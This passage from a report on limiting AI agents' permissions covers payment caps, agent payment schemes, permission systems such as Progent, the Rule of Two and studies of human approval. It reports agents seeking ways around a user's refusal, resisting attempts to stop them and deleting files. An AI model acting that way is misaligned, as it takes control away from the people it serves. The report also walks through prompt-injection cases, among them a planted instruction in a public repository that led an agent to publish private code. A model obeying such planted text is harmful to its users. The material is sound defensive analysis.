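- pay a charge she is disputing, or a bill for a service she has cancelled
- pay too early and overdraw the account that funds the payments
- miss a bill because the helper misread the due date
- leave her with a late fee when a cold month brings a $230 electricity bill, which is over the cap
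- tell her it has paid a bill when the provider refused the payment

An attacker who plants a false amount in an electricity bill can raise the payment only to $200, and the surplus becomes a credit on the customer's electricity account. The agent can spend at most $500 a month, but if the cap resets on the first, it could spend $500 on the 31st and another $500 the next day. The customer can prevent this by renewing the token herself after reading the provider's list of payments.

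Narrow limits take effort to maintain. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that limited tokens need systems to manage them and can complicate the work, and that mistakes in the rules can create new weaknesses or stop things from working. For a household, the upkeep is mostly renewing the token each month and updating the list after a change of supplier.

### Capped virtual cards

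Few people have a provider like this one, but a capped virtual card comes close. A virtual card is a card number issued without a plastic card, and some issuers let the customer restrict it to one merchant and set a monthly limit. She could create one for each company, and the issuer would decline any charge from another merchant or over the limit, no matter who entered the number.

Some of these cards lock to the first merchant that charges them, so she should make the first payment herself in case the agent picks the wrong website. The card can't restrict which customer number the agent enters, so the agent could still pay someone else's electricity bill. The card's limit also doesn't reduce what she owes, so if the issuer declines a payment, the electricity company can still charge a late fee.

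### Payment schemes for agents

With an ordinary virtual card, the merchant usually can't tell that an agent is paying or what the customer asked it to buy. Google, Visa, Mastercard and Stripe launched schemes in 2025 that address this. The table describes them as they were at launch.

| Scheme | What the user approves | What the merchant can check | What the bank or payment company can check |
|---|---|---|---|
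| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | She signs the final basket or, if she won't be present, limits such as a maximum price and a deadline | Her signature on the basket or the limits | Whether an agent took part and whether she was present |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | She links a card to an agent and sets spending instructions | That Visa recognises the agent and the agent signed this request | Whether the payment fits her instructions |
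| Mastercard Agent Pay | She links a card to a registered agent and confirms her identity | That a registered agent is paying | Which agent the payment token belongs to |
| Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens | She chooses a card and confirms the purchase | That the token is for this seller and covers the amount | Whether the charge is within the token's amount and time limits |

Google calls the signed statements mandates. The woman might sign one that allows her agent to pay the electricity company up to $200 by the 20th. Her signature comes from a key on her own device, so the agent can't raise the limit or change the payee without invalidating the signature. In Visa's scheme, the agent also signs its requests to a merchant's website, so the merchant can distinguish it from an unknown bot. Mastercard and Stripe replace the card number with a token, so a data breach at the merchant doesn't expose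 the card number.

These checks would stop a payment of $230 or a payment to a stranger, but not a $190 payment for a misread meter, because it is within the limits she signed. A signed mandate might weaken her position in a dispute, since the merchant could use it to show that she had authorised the agent to pay. The companies designed the schemes mainly for shopping, so she can use one for her bills only if the electricity company supports it.

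### How research systems choose permissions

The bill payer does the same job every month, so its owner can write the limits once. An agent with more varied work needs different limits for each task, and researchers have built systems that set them automatically.

*Progent* (2025) describes a system in which a model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Conventional software then checks every call against those rules. The model can revise the rules as the agent learns more about the task. Write *P* for the current rules, *P*′ for the proposed ones, and *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that *P* allows. If

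*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

the revision only narrows the agent's access, and Progent applies it at once. Otherwise the revision would allow something new, and it needs approval. A mathematical solver makes the comparison, so planted text that misleads the model can't widen the rules unnoticed. In tests, only 6 per cent of revisions needed approval.

The main tests used GPT-4o, an older model, and simulated a careless user who approved every revision. On AgentDojo, the benchmark with a simulated bank, attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without Progent and 1.0 per cent with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), most of the remaining failures involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled a legitimate tool's.

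*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent with hand-written rules alongside its own system, and no attack succeeded against either. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with a strict list of permitted actions on two newer models.

| System | Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without → with the system | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, automatic rules | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About as many as without it |
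| Progent, automatic rules | ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | About as many as without it |
| Progent, hand-written rules | AgentDojo, banking and workspace | 0% with the system | 59.7% in banking and 88.5% in workspace, while under attack |
| aiAuthZ, strict list | AgentDojo, banking | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80%, with no attack |

Agents fail some banking tasks even when nothing restricts them, so the 59.7 per cent doesn't mean that the rules wrongly refused the other two in five. The aiAuthZ result measures wrongful refusals more clearly. The gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and that one refusal accounts for the whole drop from 100 to 80 per cent. The test therefore covered very few distinct tasks, but the woman would meet the same refusal if she changed electricity supplier.

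The two newer models resisted every attack in that test without help, so the gateway had a drawback and no measured benefit. It did block seven calls that the models made at an attacker's direction. Strict permissions probably help less with a strong model than Progent's figures for GPT-4o suggest, though the test used only one standard attack and a real attacker could try others.

Filters that look for planted instructions can block far more legitimate work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro but reduced the share of tasks completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Attacks that AutoDojo generated automatically still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time.

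In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) arrange permissions in a hierarchy and calculate the least costly set that covers a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that they don't discuss whether there is only one such set. Suppose an agent can get an invoice from either the user's mailbox or a shared folder. Access to one doesn't include access to the other, so neither is the smaller permission, and the choice depends on the cost somebody assigns to each.

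Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, which derives limits from separate pieces of the user's request. They warn that the pieces may be ambiguous and that someone could manipulate a prompt to request more than the task needs. Because the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems, they want researchers to report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as attacks stopped.

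### Charging an agent for its access

Parkinson and colleagues propose what they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others, within an outer limit set by its owner. It pays for them by the minute from a budget that refills over time. Borrowed permissions expire automatically, and the agent can return them early to save budget. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

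*s* × (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … ),

where each *w* is the weight of one borrowed permission. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a combination of permissions that the organisation's security team has forbidden. If the combination has three parts, *s* is 1.5 when the agent has one of them and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third at any price.

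In a simulated example, a coding agent repairs a program. It borrows permission to read the code, then permission to write for six minutes, and spends 93 units in total. If it had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have spent 240. The agent therefore has a reason to ask for less, which it wouldn't have under a fixed grant.

Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and haven't tested whether real models respond to the prices. An agent might ignore them, or save budget by doing the task badly. The budget also limits how long an agent has access, but not how much harm it does in that time. In their simulated attack, a planted instruction gets the agent to borrow read access to eight private code repositories before its budget runs low, and it is the ban on combinations, not the budget, that stops the agent from publishing the code.

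### Permissions that are dangerous together

That ban comes from the "Agents Rule of Two", which Meta published in October 2025. Parkinson and colleagues apply it to three abilities: reading untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent may have any two of them in one session, but not all three.

An attacker can steal data through an agent that reads strangers' messages, has access to private files and can send email. The attacker plants an instruction in a message, and the agent finds the data and sends it out. Withholding any one of the three permissions blocks this attack. An agent that can't send email can still be fooled but can't send the files anywhere, one without private files has nothing private to leak, and one that reads nothing from strangers gives the attacker no way to instruct it. In 2025, researchers reported such an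 attack on an agent connected to GitHub, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led the agent to copy code from private ones and publish it. Withholding one permission does much less to prevent honest mistakes, since an agent with sensitive data and email can send a file to the wrong person without any attacker.

The bill payer has all three properties because it reads outside invoices, has access to her payment records, and can make payments. Giving the invoices to a helper doesn't satisfy the rule as Parkinson and colleagues apply it, because a helper shares its parent's session, and what the session has read still counts after the access ends. They would require a trusted step that cleans the data before a separate session receives it. Here, a simple program could accept only an amount below the cap and a date within the next 60 days. This would block a planted sentence,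 but not a false amount below the cap.

Labelling tools by these properties is easier than examining every combination. An agent with 40 tools has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, but the tools need only 120 labels, three each. But a single wrong label can defeat the rule. A tool that opens web pages looks read-only, yet an agent can send data out by including it in the address of a page it requests.

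*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) proposes using a list of banned combinations together with a ceiling for each job role and a classifier that identifies the current task. No such list covers everything an agent can infer. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that combines a user's calendar, location, email and contacts and works out relationships that none of them shows alone.

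### Guidance from Singapore, OWASP and NIST

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an international statement of AI safety research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents puts least privilege first among ten principles and calls it one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement, though not yet an enforceable regulation. It advises developers to tie permissions to the current task, adjust them as the task changes and require explicit authorisation for any increase. The organisation that deploys an agent decides which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud platform isolates the agent from other systems.

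OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, uses the term "least agency" in its list of the main risks of agentic applications. Least agency means avoiding unnecessary autonomy, so it also applies to whether a job needs an agent at all. The woman's broadband, phone and insurance bills are about the same every month, and automatic payments could cover them. That would leave the agent with only the electricity and water bills and reduce its monthly cap from $500 to $280.

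The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on identity. In 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a paper on how organisations can identify, authenticate and authorise agents, and NIST began a wider initiative on agent standards. Identifying an agent doesn't limit what it can do, but it addresses a practical obstacle to the other advice, since a payment provider can't apply a $280 cap to an agent it can't distinguish from its customer.

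The woman would do best to start with OWASP's question, because a payment she automates without an agent needs no permissions or agent identity.

### When a narrow grant isn't available

Ordinary requests, such as "sort out my bills", are often too vague to translate into narrow permissions, and vague requests also make attacks easier. *AutoDojo* divided the banking tasks in AgentDojo into three groups by how much they left the agent to decide. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time on the most open tasks, 23.2 per cent on the middle group and 13.9 per cent on fully specified tasks. The groups were small, so the rates are uncertain, but the same pattern broadly held in AgentDojo's other applications.

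Even when a user knows exactly what data an agent needs, the service may not offer access that narrow. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and found signs that Google's permissions were too coarse, so apps had to fetch raw data and filter it themselves. An agent that needs invoices from five companies may have to request access to the whole mailbox. *OAuthHub* proposes a local hub that still has broad access but gives each app only the data it needs. Forwarding selected messages to a separate mailbox for the agent achieves much the same.

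An agent that works through a signed-in browser gets the user's whole session, even if she meant to grant only part of it. *Progent*'s rules don't apply to graphical interfaces, where the agent's action may be a click at a certain point on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the requests a browser sends to a website, because a request to add a payee is recognisable however the agent clicked. This relies on website developers to explain what their site's requests do, and few users can count on their bank or electricity company to do so.

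If the woman signs in to the electricity company's website for her agent, a capped card limits what the agent can spend there, but the agent may still be able to change her tariff or cancel her supply. Some companies let customers pay with only a customer number and a card, without signing in. That is the better option for her because the agent can pay the bill without using a signed-in session.

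## Human approval of actions that cannot be undone

A capped card suits small bills, but the roofer's $2,000 deposit is more than the woman would let an agent spend on its own. She can have the agent prepare the payment and the bank hold it until she approves. Banks want something similar when they insist that a person authorise outgoing money.

Requiring the account owner's approval for irreversible actions can replace withholding the account only if the service can hold each action until the owner answers, the agent can't answer for the owner, and the owner can tell from the request whether the action is right. The service must also require approval for changes that would weaken these protections. For example, if an agent can change the phone number that receives a bank's approval requests, an attacker who hijacks the agent can approve his own payments.

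### A sound approval step

Suppose her bank offers approvals that work like this:

1. The agent submits the $2,000 payment, and the bank holds it.
2. The bank's app on her phone shows the payee's name and account number, the amount and the effect: she has never paid this account before, and she can't cancel the payment after approving it.
3. She checks the details against the roofer's written quote and approves with her fingerprint, on a phone the agent can't operate.
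4. The bank applies the approval to that payment alone. If the agent changes the payee or the amount, the bank asks her again.
5. The approval works once and expires after ten minutes.

If an agent is about to pay a $2,000 deposit to the wrong roofer, one with a similar name, the user has a good chance of noticing. She has much less chance if the agent asks for approval in its own chat window. The agent doesn't know it has the wrong roofer, so its question would read the same for either one. A hijacked agent could also write whatever the attacker liked.

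Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the model that reviews commands in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Human reviewers also need protection from an agent's persuasion.

If the user refuses a bank payment to a roofer, the agent shouldn't be able to pay the roofer by card instead. Agents tend to look for a way around a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also notes.

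An accurate description of an action can still hide what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the file contains the data the user said not to send.

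One study recommends an approval screen that repeats the user's original instruction, shows the exact action and what it would do in combination with earlier steps, and links to the evidence. The study compared this design with three simpler ones, using 80 volunteers who each made 12 decisions. Half the requests were malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
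|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best screen more than halved unsafe approvals, but people took twice as long and still approved nearly a quarter of the malicious requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Rearranging those facts seemed to help further, but that gain could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each screen. Half the requests in the study were malicious. Real users see malicious requests far less often, so they would probably be less alert.

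### What a high acceptance rate means

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. The company treats this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The rate alone can't show whether users are careless. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *f* the share of harmless requests a user refuses, and *m* the share of harmful requests she approves. Her acceptance rate is

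(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *hm*.

Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. The first user refuses only those 30, and the second refuses 3 per cent of requests at random. Both accept 97 per cent of requests, but the second user accepts about 29 of the harmful ones. A researcher has to know which requests are harmful to tell the two users apart.

Anthropic arranged a test with 1,053 paid testers on a coding job. Partway through, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

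The testers weren't working on their own files, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, though testers who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner. Users seem to take larger decisions more seriously. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, although many may just want a different plan.

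Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking set-up script authorises whatever it contains.

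### Approvals by people who don't write software

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied everyday tasks closer to the woman's. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

Participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 40 per cent of those that nobody had requested. Eleven of 34 let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass. Some of the extra actions may have been welcome, since 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32 per cent, which is still high for such purchases, deletions and public posts. However, no real money was at stake.

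Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked to approve. Perhaps they felt that anything covered by their own rules had already been checked. Owners who already know they don't want an agent to do something should forbid it in advance, because they may approve it when asked.

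Deception makes supervision even harder. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that attackers had compromised. Fewer than one in ten noticed anything odd when they saw only a static warning, compared with about a quarter when an alert interrupted them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire out reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

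### Asking less often

An owner can read each approval request carefully only if she receives few of them. By the figures used earlier, an agent that does 20 tasks a week makes about 500 tool calls, of which about four are irreversible. Requiring approval only for the irreversible calls gives her about four requests a week to read, instead of about 500.

Automatic review can further reduce the number of actions that need human approval. In Anthropic's March tests, its reviewing software wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic warns that the software doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

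Adding an inattentive person to such software may achieve little. In the test with 1,053 people, the automatic reviewer let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of them, or about 5 per cent. Their overall refusal rate was 13.6 per cent, so the commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

### What agent makers block or confirm

Agent makers have their own rules for sensitive sites. The table compares the rules for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, with those for several OpenAI products. It draws on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, OpenAI help pages, the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* and a report by the technology site Notebookcheck.

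| Situation | Claude in Chrome | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a bank's website | It asks permission first | In the Atlas browser, it pauses to make sure the user is watching |
| The agent reaches a checkout | It may not buy anything, in any mode | ChatGPT agent needs the user's input |
| A site requires a password | 1Password can fill it in without showing it to Claude | The user types it herself, by taking over the browser or through a secure form |

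Anthropic also bans trades in every mode and requires explicit permission before Claude gives another app access or enters sensitive information. It still advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, and recommends a separate browser profile with no access to them. OpenAI suggests that users avoid sensitive logins and log out when the agent has finished.

Anthropic's pages don't fully agree. The troubleshooting page lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the sites that Claude may block by default. That may be left over from the product's pilot, which blocked financial services outright, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. One copy of the permissions guide prohibits permanent deletions, while another allows them with explicit permission.

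The rules may also work differently in practice. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. The checkout rule may still have applied, since reading email isn't a purchase. With Claude's chatbot set to "Needs approval", the software once approved the creation of an email draft by itself. A draft does little harm, but a user who picks that setting expects to decide whether it is created.

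Both companies have changed their products since then. Even so, an owner is safer relying on an approval step that her bank enforces. That step works with any agent and doesn't depend on the agent following its maker's rules, which GPT-6 Astra didn't always do in OpenAI's tests.

### Delays and second approvers

A bank could also hold an irreversible payment for 24 hours, as some smart-contract wallets can, alert the owner, and send it unless she cancels. But if she misses the alert, the payment goes through, whereas an approval step would block it until she approved it.

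She therefore needs an alert that the agent can't hide. An email won't do if the agent sorts her inbox, because the agent might archive it. Without an alert, the hold has to last at least as long as the time between her checks. If she opens her banking app at 8 a.m. every day, a 24-hour hold always gives her a chance to cancel, but a 12-hour hold expires before she sees any payment the agent makes between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. An attacker might also wait until she goes on holiday, when she may not check the app.

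*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported failures, found that an agent's work could in principle leave time to intervene, but in its incidents the chance passed before anyone could use it. In other cases, people tried to stop the agent and failed to regain control. The owner should therefore be able to cancel directly with the bank, because telling the agent to stop may not work, as Summer Yue found when her agent was clearing her inbox.

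Holding a payment can delay the work it is for. A roofer, for example, may not order materials until he has the deposit. To reduce delays, a bank could hold only first payments to new payees, large withdrawals and changes to contact details. If a customer makes 60 payments a year and four go to new payees, the other 56 would go through immediately. Holds suit email, because nobody has read an unsent message, but not share trades, because the price can move during the hold.

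A second approver can help too, especially in a company. If each of two people independently catches a share *c* of harmful requests, and either can refuse, together they catch

1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>2</sup>.

Adding a second tired reviewer helps much less than giving one reviewer a clear screen. If each reviewer catches 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, two would catch 25 per cent. With Hossain and colleagues' best screen, participants caught 76 per cent, and two together would catch 94 per cent.

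The formula also overstates how well two people catch errors, because both may misread the same screen, or each may assume that the other has checked. They are more likely to catch errors if they check different things. For example, an accounts clerk could compare the payment with the invoice while a manager phones the supplier on a number already on file. A couple could divide the checks in the same way, using separate logins, and a multi-signature wallet allows a similar arrangement for cryptocurrency.

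### Which acts suit approval

Approval works best for rare actions that happen at a single moment and that the owner can understand from one screen, such as the first payment to a roofer, a new recovery address for her email, or the transfer of her web domain. She can check each request against something she already knows, and she will keep reading the requests because she gets so few.

Human approval works badly for frequent actions. Someone whose agent makes forty small payments a week will soon approve them without looking. A spending cap with a fixed list of payees protects her better. She can approve the list once a month, provided the bank refuses payments to anyone else.

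Human approval also works poorly for technical work, even when the reviewer makes an effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. The developer who lost his course platform had also considered the command that deleted it and thought it logical. A tested backup protects work like this better than an approval prompt.

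Approval protects owners least when an agent can do harm just by reading something. In Yan's study, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the agent read their bank transactions, though their task didn't require it. A request to read looks harmless because nothing in the account changes. Owners should withhold password vaults because once an agent has read one, refusing its next request can't undo the disclosure.
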